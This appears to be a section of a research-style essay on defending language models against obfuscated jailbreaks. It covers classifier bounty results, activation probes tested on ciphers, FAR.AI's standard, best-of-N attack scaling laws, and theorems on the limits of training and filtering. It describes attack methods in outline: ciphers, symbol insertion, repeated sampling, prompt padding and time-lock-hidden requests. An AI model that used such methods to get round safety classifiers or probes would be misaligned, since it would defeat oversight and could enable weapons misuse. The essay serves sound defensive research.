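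The most complete jailbreaks show a similar trend. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack did so on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme did so on either of the last two systems, although participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final one. According to a footnote, however, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

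### Probes that read the model's activity

A separate classifier has to decode a cipher for itself. An activation probe can skip that step, because the model has already done the decoding. The probes in Anthropic's system are very simple. They multiply each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight and add up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activity the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

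He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tested whether such probes still work when a request is in cipher. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with unenciphered text and never retrained it. The probe looks for several stretches of text that all suggest harm, so one alarming word in an innocent conversation is less likely to trigger it. They then applied five character-level ciphers, each rare enough in pretraining data that the model couldn't read it. For each cipher, they also made an adapted version of the model, teaching it the cipher with enciphered conversations and worked examples.

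The figures below show how often the probe ranked a harmful input above a harmless one (50 percent is chance).

| Kind of cipher | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for characters | 61.3% | 98.0% |
| Grid coordinates for letters | 61.5% | 97.1% |
| Letter substitution | 61.5% | 98.7% |
| Reordering, first scheme | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Reordering, second scheme | 64.2% | 98.9% |

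Three other probe designs showed the same pattern, scoring 57 to 67 percent on the original model and 96 to 99 percent on the adapted ones. On plain text, the main probe scored 99.9 percent.

So the probe almost completely failed on a cipher that the model couldn't read, but worked well once the model could read it. This is useful in a safeguard because an attacker gains little from a cipher that the model doesn't understand, and as soon as the model learns a new form of text, the probe can use the same knowledge. Similarly, a probe trained only on English scored 99.7 percent on conversations in other languages, almost the same as on English.

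The scores somewhat overstate how well the probe works. A drop from 99.9 percent to between 97.1 and 98.9 percent means the probe ranks a pair of inputs wrongly 11 to 29 times in 1,000 instead of once. A deployed safeguard also has to work at a very low false-alarm rate, and an average score like this can hide big differences at such a rate. In the same paper, one older probe scored 97.4 percent, yet the new design caught about a third more harmful exchanges at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. He and colleagues don't report how much the probe catches at that rate for the ciphers.

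Li and colleagues' detector also read a model that had learned a new form of text, and its score fell further, from about 99 to 80 percent. Their test was harder in one respect, because each harmless request closely matched a harmful one. The main biology test by He and colleagues took its harmless prompts from everyday conversations, which should be much easier to tell apart from weapons questions. All the probes and a fine-tuned classifier did worse when the harmless prompts were full of alarming biological terms.

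He and colleagues acknowledge that no attacker in their study knew about the probe or tried to weaken its signal. An attacker might, for instance, pad a request with harmless material. Their result therefore shows that a cipher alone doesn't hide harm from a probe, but not that a probe will withstand someone trying to defeat it.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

Several working defences are in production, but many developers have yet to decide whether to use them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard along with its July 2026 rankings. Under this standard, a developer should have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, such that no known or easily found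 attack built from FAR.AI's 67 techniques can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Those techniques include the 17 transformations, so the standard covers obfuscation.

A model that fails the standard has weaknesses its developer could have prevented, but one that passes isn't necessarily secure, especially against adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues plan to cover in later versions.

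Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including text filters that can decode common encodings and take account of earlier turns in the conversation. Because obfuscation can often get past text filters, they also advise adding probes and monitoring the model's private reasoning. This reasoning is a promising place to look for disguised requests because it doesn't have to follow the user's formatting instructions, so a model that answers in cipher may still have planned the answer in plain English.

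*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that all the weaknesses FAR.AI found are fixable. Each belongs to a known class of attack, and the defences are public and already running in other companies' products. The best evidence for this is the gap between developers' results in FAR.AI's own tests. If Anthropic's latest system is as cheap as it appears, cost is no longer a strong reason to leave the weaknesses unfixed.

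The method is not fully public, because Sharma and colleagues deliberately withheld some details for security reasons. The strongest developers also built up their defences over more than a year. Another company could probably reach the same level, but not just by copying a paper. FAR.AI's test contains only harmful requests, so a developer could pass it by blocking most questions about chemistry. The standard also needs to limit refusals of harmless requests before a pass can be strong evidence of quality.

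The claim is also limited to bringing weak developers up to the level of strong ones against fixed attacks in a few dangerous subjects. It doesn't imply that the strong developers have solved obfuscation, and it is of little help with open-weight models.

### Whether classifiers inherit the weakness

One objection is that classifiers are trained too. If safety training fails on forms of text it didn't cover, a classifier's training should fail in the same way, and the developer has only moved the problem from the model to the classifier.

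Considerable evidence supports the objection. Llama Guard's detection of harmful requests fell from 96 to 39 percent under a single disguise. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that Llama Guard let through an average of about 90 percent of inputs across seven benchmarks when inserted symbols broke up the words. Published tests can also make coverage look better than it is. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a filter, was trained on eight transformations and tested on eight, but five were the same. The three new ones were all capitals, all lower case and informal rewording, which are a weak test of unfamiliar forms.

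A separate classifier can be more vulnerable than the model if it can't decode a cipher that the model can. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, some complex ciphers got past Anthropic's deployed classifier more than half the time, though they also reduced the model's capability.

Still, a classifier has a single task, so an attacker has fewer competing objectives to exploit than with the model. The classifier can also read the model's answer, so disguising the request does not help if the answer comes back in plain words. If the answer is disguised too, the model has more work to do and usually does it less well. The attacker therefore needs a prompt that the model will understand and answer without any classifier recognising the attack at any point in the exchange.

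Developers can also update a classifier quickly by adding a rule to its constitution, generating new examples and retraining it. The main model doesn't change, so its other skills are not at risk. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to block the technique that had led to the suspension of Fable 5. However, fast updates don't help against a disguise that nobody has reported yet.

How much protection the extra layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the model:

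P(harmful answer gets through) = P(model complies) × P(classifier misses it, given that the model complies).

Suppose a model complies with 10 percent of disguised harmful requests and a classifier misses 5 percent of the same requests. If the failures are unrelated, 0.5 percent of the requests get through. If the model complies with every request the classifier misses, 5 percent get through. A rare form of text that neither the model's safety training nor the classifier's training covered would move the share towards 5 percent.

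Mixing different kinds of safeguard should therefore work better than adding more of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues found some support for this in about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Two separate classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with a separate classifier's, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The probe avoids the reading problem because it can process a cipher exactly when the model can. It still has the training problem, since its weights come from a limited set of examples and a request can be harmful in a way that none of them covered.

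## Mathematical arguments about what training and filtering can achieve

Even the best safeguards let a few attacks through, and an attacker can usually try again. Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 1.4 percent on Gray Swan's chemical test, an attacker with 50 tries would have about a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once, by the earlier formula for N independent tries with success chance p, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

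### Why the average misleads

This calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that 90 percent of requests never succeed and the other 10 percent have a 14 percent chance on each try. The average is still 1.4 percent, but after 50 tries at each request, only about 10 percent have succeeded, and further tries achieve almost nothing. The table compares these two cases with a third that has the same average but in which the chances vary more smoothly.

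| How the chance of success varies | Requests broken after 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 500 tries | 5,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every request | 1.4% | 13.2% | 50.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 14% for a tenth of requests, zero for the rest | 1.4% | 7.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Spread out, with many requests close to zero | 1.4% | 11.8% | 35.9% | 74.4% | 91.7% |

For a given average success rate per try, variation between requests always lowers the share that an attacker breaks with repeated tries, because many of the extra tries go to requests that would have broken anyway. But variation also makes some requests much easier to break than average. If a tenth of requests succeed 14 percent of the time and the rest never do, the average is 1.4 percent. Each request in that tenth takes about 7 tries on average, compared with about 71 if every request succeeded 1.4 percent of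 the time. If that tenth included the most dangerous requests, the model would be less safe than one with a 1.4 percent success rate on every request.

As *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out, the formula describes a real attacker only if the tries also differ from one another. Sending the same prompt 50 times to a model that always gives the same answer counts as only one try.

### The power law and the dispute about it

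Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how success grew over as many as 10,000 slightly varied versions of each of 159 harmful requests. For many models the results roughly followed

−log(share of requests broken) = a × N⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law. Once most requests have broken, the left side nearly equals the share still unbroken, so multiplying the number of tries by ten always divides that share by about the same factor. Using only the first 1,000 tries, the team could forecast the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

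The result is odd at first sight. A single request with success chance p remains unbroken after N tries with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially, and that is far faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked that individual requests do behave this way and showed how the slower overall curve comes from averaging them. After N tries, the requests left over are mostly those with a success chance below about 1/N, so progress depends on how many requests are nearly impossible. The easiest case to work out is one where the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unbroken is then

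∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ dp = 1 / (N + 1).

Ten percent of requests remain after 9 tries and 1 percent after 99. This decline follows a power law, even though the chance that any individual request remains falls exponentially with the number of tries.

More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the number of requests with a success chance near p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ for very small p. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 data. Every request succeeded against it within the permitted number of tries, so it had no long tail of nearly impossible requests, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

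Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method. They assume that success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 (the last row of the table uses one). For large N, the share of unbroken requests is then proportional to N⁻ᵅ, where α describes how many requests are close to impossible. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They often found α below 1, which means that doubling the number of tries breaks fewer than half of the remaining requests. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. On GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did worse than another on the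 first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli agrees that variation between requests slows the attacker down but disputes the exact power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of the success chance varies between requests roughly along a bell curve. This leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent keeps rising with the number of tries, N. In Biroli's data, it rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 variations per request and extrapolated to 10,000. On two open language models, the predicted share of unbroken requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while Feng and colleagues' method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

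Biroli also offers an explanation for reports that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Any test uses a limited number of requests. Once all but the hardest have broken, the curve depends only on that last request, and a single request always behaves exponentially. The switch to exponential growth comes later when the test includes more requests.

The evidence favours Biroli on the shape of the curve, though it comes from small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and a single set of 400 requests. The main automated judge was poor. When people checked a sample of the answers it flagged from one model, they considered only 14 percent harmful. But the extrapolations were about as accurate with a stricter judge, so the shape is more trustworthy than the success rates. Hughes and colleagues' 2024 results hint at the same shape, because their forecasts were too low for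 the models that ended with the highest success rates, as expected if the exponent rises.

Both curves imply that every request breaks eventually, but only because they assume that the chance of success is never exactly zero. Under Biroli's stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never broke. Even 10,000 failures in a row would only show that the chance of success is probably below 0.03 percent, so no experiment of this kind can distinguish a behaviour that training has removed from one that it has made very rare.

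### Behaviour that is rare but not gone

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back.

They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before the model has read any prompt. Safety training makes α small. The theorem needs P₋ to behave badly whatever the prompt. It also needs the two sources to stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence from P₋ raises the logarithm of the odds in its favour by more than some fixed amount β, on average.

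The proof is mostly Bayes' rule. After the model has read a prompt s, the odds that the text comes from the bad source are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

Take a prompt of n sentences drawn from P₋. On average, the logarithm of the last ratio is more than βn, so at least one prompt must do that well. The ratio for that prompt is above e^(βn), and this will overtake any starting odds, however small, if n is large enough. The model then behaves almost exactly like P₋. The number of sentences that guarantees this is

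(1 / β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4),

where ε is the remaining gap between the model's average behaviour score and the worst level the theorem guarantees, on a scale from −1 to 1.

This result is discouraging for training because the number of sentences an attacker needs depends on the logarithm of α. With β at 5 and ε at 0.01, a behaviour with a starting weight of one in a million takes about four sentences to bring back. If further training makes it a million times rarer, the attacker needs about seven. Fixed instructions at the start of the conversation also help only in proportion to their length. A conversation is somewhat harder for the attacker than a single long prompt, because the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good source.

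Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B. They could not extract the bad source from inside the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text as a substitute. The original model began to behave badly after about three sentences of this text, close to the predicted length. They estimated that β was about five times as large after safety training as before. From this they conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

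The theorem is directly about training. It assumes that training never makes a harmful sentence strictly impossible, which is easy to accept because a language model gives every possible token some probability. But it also requires something much stronger, that the model contains a whole source of text that stays bad under every prompt and always remains distinguishable from the good source. A well-trained assistant may not contain such a source. It has seen many conversations in which a user writes something awful and the assistant replies properly, so the good source also gives that user's text a fairly high probability. The ratio between the text's probabilities under the bad and good sources then stops growing, and the proof no longer works. The experiment doesn't settle whether well-trained assistants meet the requirement, because it used an old model and tested traits such as agreeableness,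 not requests for dangerous help.

The theorem applies even less directly to simple transformations, because the prompt in the proof is a stretch of typical bad behaviour, not a request in cipher. A cipher could have the same effect if enciphered text were much more typical of some part of the model that never refuses than of the rest. This would fit Li and colleagues' experiments, in which models that had learned a new alphabet from harmless, fully answered examples often answered harmful requests in it. But Wolf and colleagues did not measure β for any cipher, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether a particular one will work. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model writes, and that sentence can be bad behaviour without leading to a correct or useful answer.

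More recent theory addresses other questions about training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, concerns the best result any training method could achieve with a given base model and reward. A model could reach that limit and still be vulnerable to prompts that undo its training.

### Judging an answer by its meaning

Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not consider filters. A filter that read only the answers might catch the model's mistakes, unless the answers were also disguised. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argued that such disguise defeats any filter that judges answers by their meaning.

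One argument about filtering rests on two assumptions. The first, which is reasonable, is that if a filter should block a text, it should also block any disguised version that the recipient knows how to reverse, since the recipient gets the same content either way. The second is that the model can follow a user's instructions to apply any reversible transformation to its answer. Together, these assumptions imply that the filter must allow either every possible answer or none.

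Suppose a filter must stop a model from revealing how a film ends but let it give out soup recipes. For any given recipe, some reversible rule turns a sentence revealing the ending into that recipe. The filter cannot determine whether the user has this rule, so the recipe could be an encoded version of the ending, and the principle requires the filter to block it. The same reasoning applies to every other harmless text, so the filter must block everything unless nothing is forbidden.

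The proof is correct, but it assumes that the filter must block anything that could conceivably be a disguise. Real filters work with probabilities, and a request for a soup recipe is almost always innocent. The example is also odd because the user would have to know the film's ending already to write a rule that turns it into a chosen recipe. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker usually doesn't know the answer beforehand and needs a rule that works on any text.

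That makes the theorem much less relevant to simple transformations. A general rule such as a letter substitution produces text that looks nothing like a recipe, so a filter can detect it and try to decode it. The enormous number of possible substitutions doesn't prevent this, since Shen and Smith's small model learned to solve new ones without trying them all. Strong encryption is harder to handle because the filter can't decode it and can only block whatever looks random, which would also hinder people with a legitimate use for encoded data.

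Real models also don't fully meet the assumption about transformations, because they make mistakes when they rewrite text by a complicated rule. However, Glukhov and colleagues note that a model that can run code could apply the rule exactly. More importantly, the theorem covers only filters that see the answer alone. It therefore does not apply to Anthropic's exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together, or to the company's activation probes, which read the model's internal activity.

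A separate argument in the same paper concerns filtering requests. A user can send a small program for decoding the rest of the message, and the filter then has to determine what the program does. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, implies that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and they compare the practical problem to malware detection, which also has no general solution. The comparison is good, but it can also support a more hopeful conclusion, because antivirus software catches a great deal of malware despite Rice's theorem.

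Both arguments concern an outside filter that has to determine what a text means, so neither shows that training must fail. The model is better placed than a filter to stop a disguised answer, because it has to produce the content before or while encoding it. If training gets the model to refuse at that point, there is nothing left to filter. Only one of Glukhov and colleagues' arguments would apply even to a perfectly trained model. They observe that a user can collect several harmless answers in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. No single request is objectionable or disguised, so there is no reason for the model or a filter to block it. Partly for this reason, they recommend treating the whole problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring.

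### A filter weaker than the model

A filter usually has to use much less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that this difference can make harmful prompts undetectable to the filter. Their work later appeared at the ICLR conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

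The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which lock a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computing. The sender can make the puzzle quickly, but everyone else has to work through a long series of steps to open it. Each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't make this faster.

The best-known design uses repeated squaring. For example, a solver might start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut, which begins by multiplying 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. A real puzzle uses far more squarings and replaces 77 with a number so large that only the puzzle's maker knows its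 factors. Nobody has proved that there is no other shortcut, but cryptographers have good reason to assume there is none.

Ball and colleagues use a time-lock puzzle to hide a request inside an innocent-looking prompt. They start with a program that writes ordinary prompts by making random choices between words. The attacker replaces the random numbers behind these choices with the puzzle and the request, which is encrypted using the puzzle's solution as the key. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, these look like random numbers, so the finished prompt reads like any other. The model recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

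A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from an innocent one. If it could, it could also be used to quickly tell the encrypted package from random numbers, which the puzzle is supposed to make impossible. The filter therefore has to let the harmful prompts through or block the innocent ones too.

The theorem needs several conditions besides the existence of time-lock puzzles. The filter must run significantly faster than the model or, as lecture notes from MIT (2026) restate it, use substantially less computation. The filter can send the model test prompts during training, but it has no access to the model's internals when the model is in use. Innocent prompts must also vary widely, since a filter could otherwise keep a list of them. The theorem establishes only that there are models for which filtering fails in this way. The model in the proof checks the wording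 of every prompt for a hidden puzzle, which no ordinary assistant does.

Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that cost its victims more than $60 million in 2016. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't make this particular weakness more likely to appear in a commercial model.

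The theorem still allows for filters that catch simple transformations. Undoing a letter shift takes almost no computing, so a filter that fails to do it probably just lacks the right training. The result resembles a formal version of Wei and colleagues' warning about filters less capable than the model. In practice, the filter usually lags the model in skill, and a developer can narrow that gap by training the filter, but no training would let it solve a time-lock puzzle in less time than the puzzle requires.

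Ball and colleagues have a related theorem about answers. Even a filter that runs for longer than the model may be unable to recognise harmful answers if judging the harm takes an enormous amount of computing. They have in mind cases like a complicated business plan whose harmful consequences are hard to foresee. A weapon recipe in cipher is different, because its harm is obvious to an expert who can decode it.

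### Putting judgment inside the model

The title of Ball and colleagues' 2025 paper refers to their conclusion that intelligence and judgment can't be separated. Only the model has the computing power to find out what a hidden request says, so only the model can decide whether to carry it out. A developer could make the filter as powerful as the model, but would then have to make sure the filter was safe, and might as well use it instead of the model.

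The proof supports this reading. Once the specially built model has unlocked the request, it handles it as if it had arrived in plain words. If the model would have refused the plain request, hiding it gains the attacker nothing. The theorem is therefore a problem for developers who rely on a filter to protect a model that would otherwise comply, but it doesn't rule out a model that works out what a request means and then refuses. Li and colleagues' models that wrote out each request in English first are a modest example. The theorem also doesn't apply to activation probes, because they use what the model itself has worked out.

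Ball and colleagues show that judgment outside the model is not always enough, but their theorem doesn't prove that training will succeed, because developers may not know how to put that judgment inside the model. Current models can understand a request and still make the wrong decision, as the early o1 models did with requests in the past tense. Wolf and colleagues' theorem, if its assumptions hold, also limits what training can do for a model on its own.

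The argument that an equally powerful filter would be pointless also seems hasty. Two equally able people can usefully check each other's work, and a developer could likewise run a second model of equal ability purely as a judge. This would perhaps double the cost, and it would help most if the two models had different blind spots.

The theorems also do not prove, even taken together, that combining training and filtering must fail. Wolf and colleagues' prompts consist of conspicuously bad text, which a filter could often recognise. Ball and colleagues' prompts look innocent to a filter, but they work only if the model would comply with them. An attacker facing both defences would need a prompt that looks innocent and also overcomes the model's refusal, and neither theorem guarantees that such a prompt exists.

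### Worst cases and everyday failure rates

All three results concern the worst case. They show that some failure is possible under certain assumptions, whereas a failure rate also depends on what people actually send:

failure rate = sum over all prompts of (how often people send the prompt × how often it gets a harmful answer).

A proof that a bad prompt exists means that the second factor can be large in at least one term of this sum. The theorems don't constrain the first factor, which could be one in ten or one in a trillion. For ordinary users, who aren't looking for such prompts, it may well be close to zero.

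The theorems differ on how hard it is for an attacker to find a prompt that works, which is the important question for security. Wolf and colleagues also proved that, with one further assumption, most sufficiently long passages from the bad source will work, so an attacker with a good imitation of that source would not have to search for long. The attacker in Ball and colleagues' theorem can produce harmful prompts quickly too, but only for a model built to unlock them. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem assumes that the model will cooperate, so it does not address the search for a prompt.

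A worst-case proof can't put an upper limit on failures either. A carelessly trained model may fail on a common letter shift that any competent filter would catch, and the careless training is enough to explain the failure. The theorems also can't explain the large gap that FAR.AI found between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. To the extent that the theorems apply to commercial models, they apply to both, so the difference must come from the developers' choices about training and filtering.
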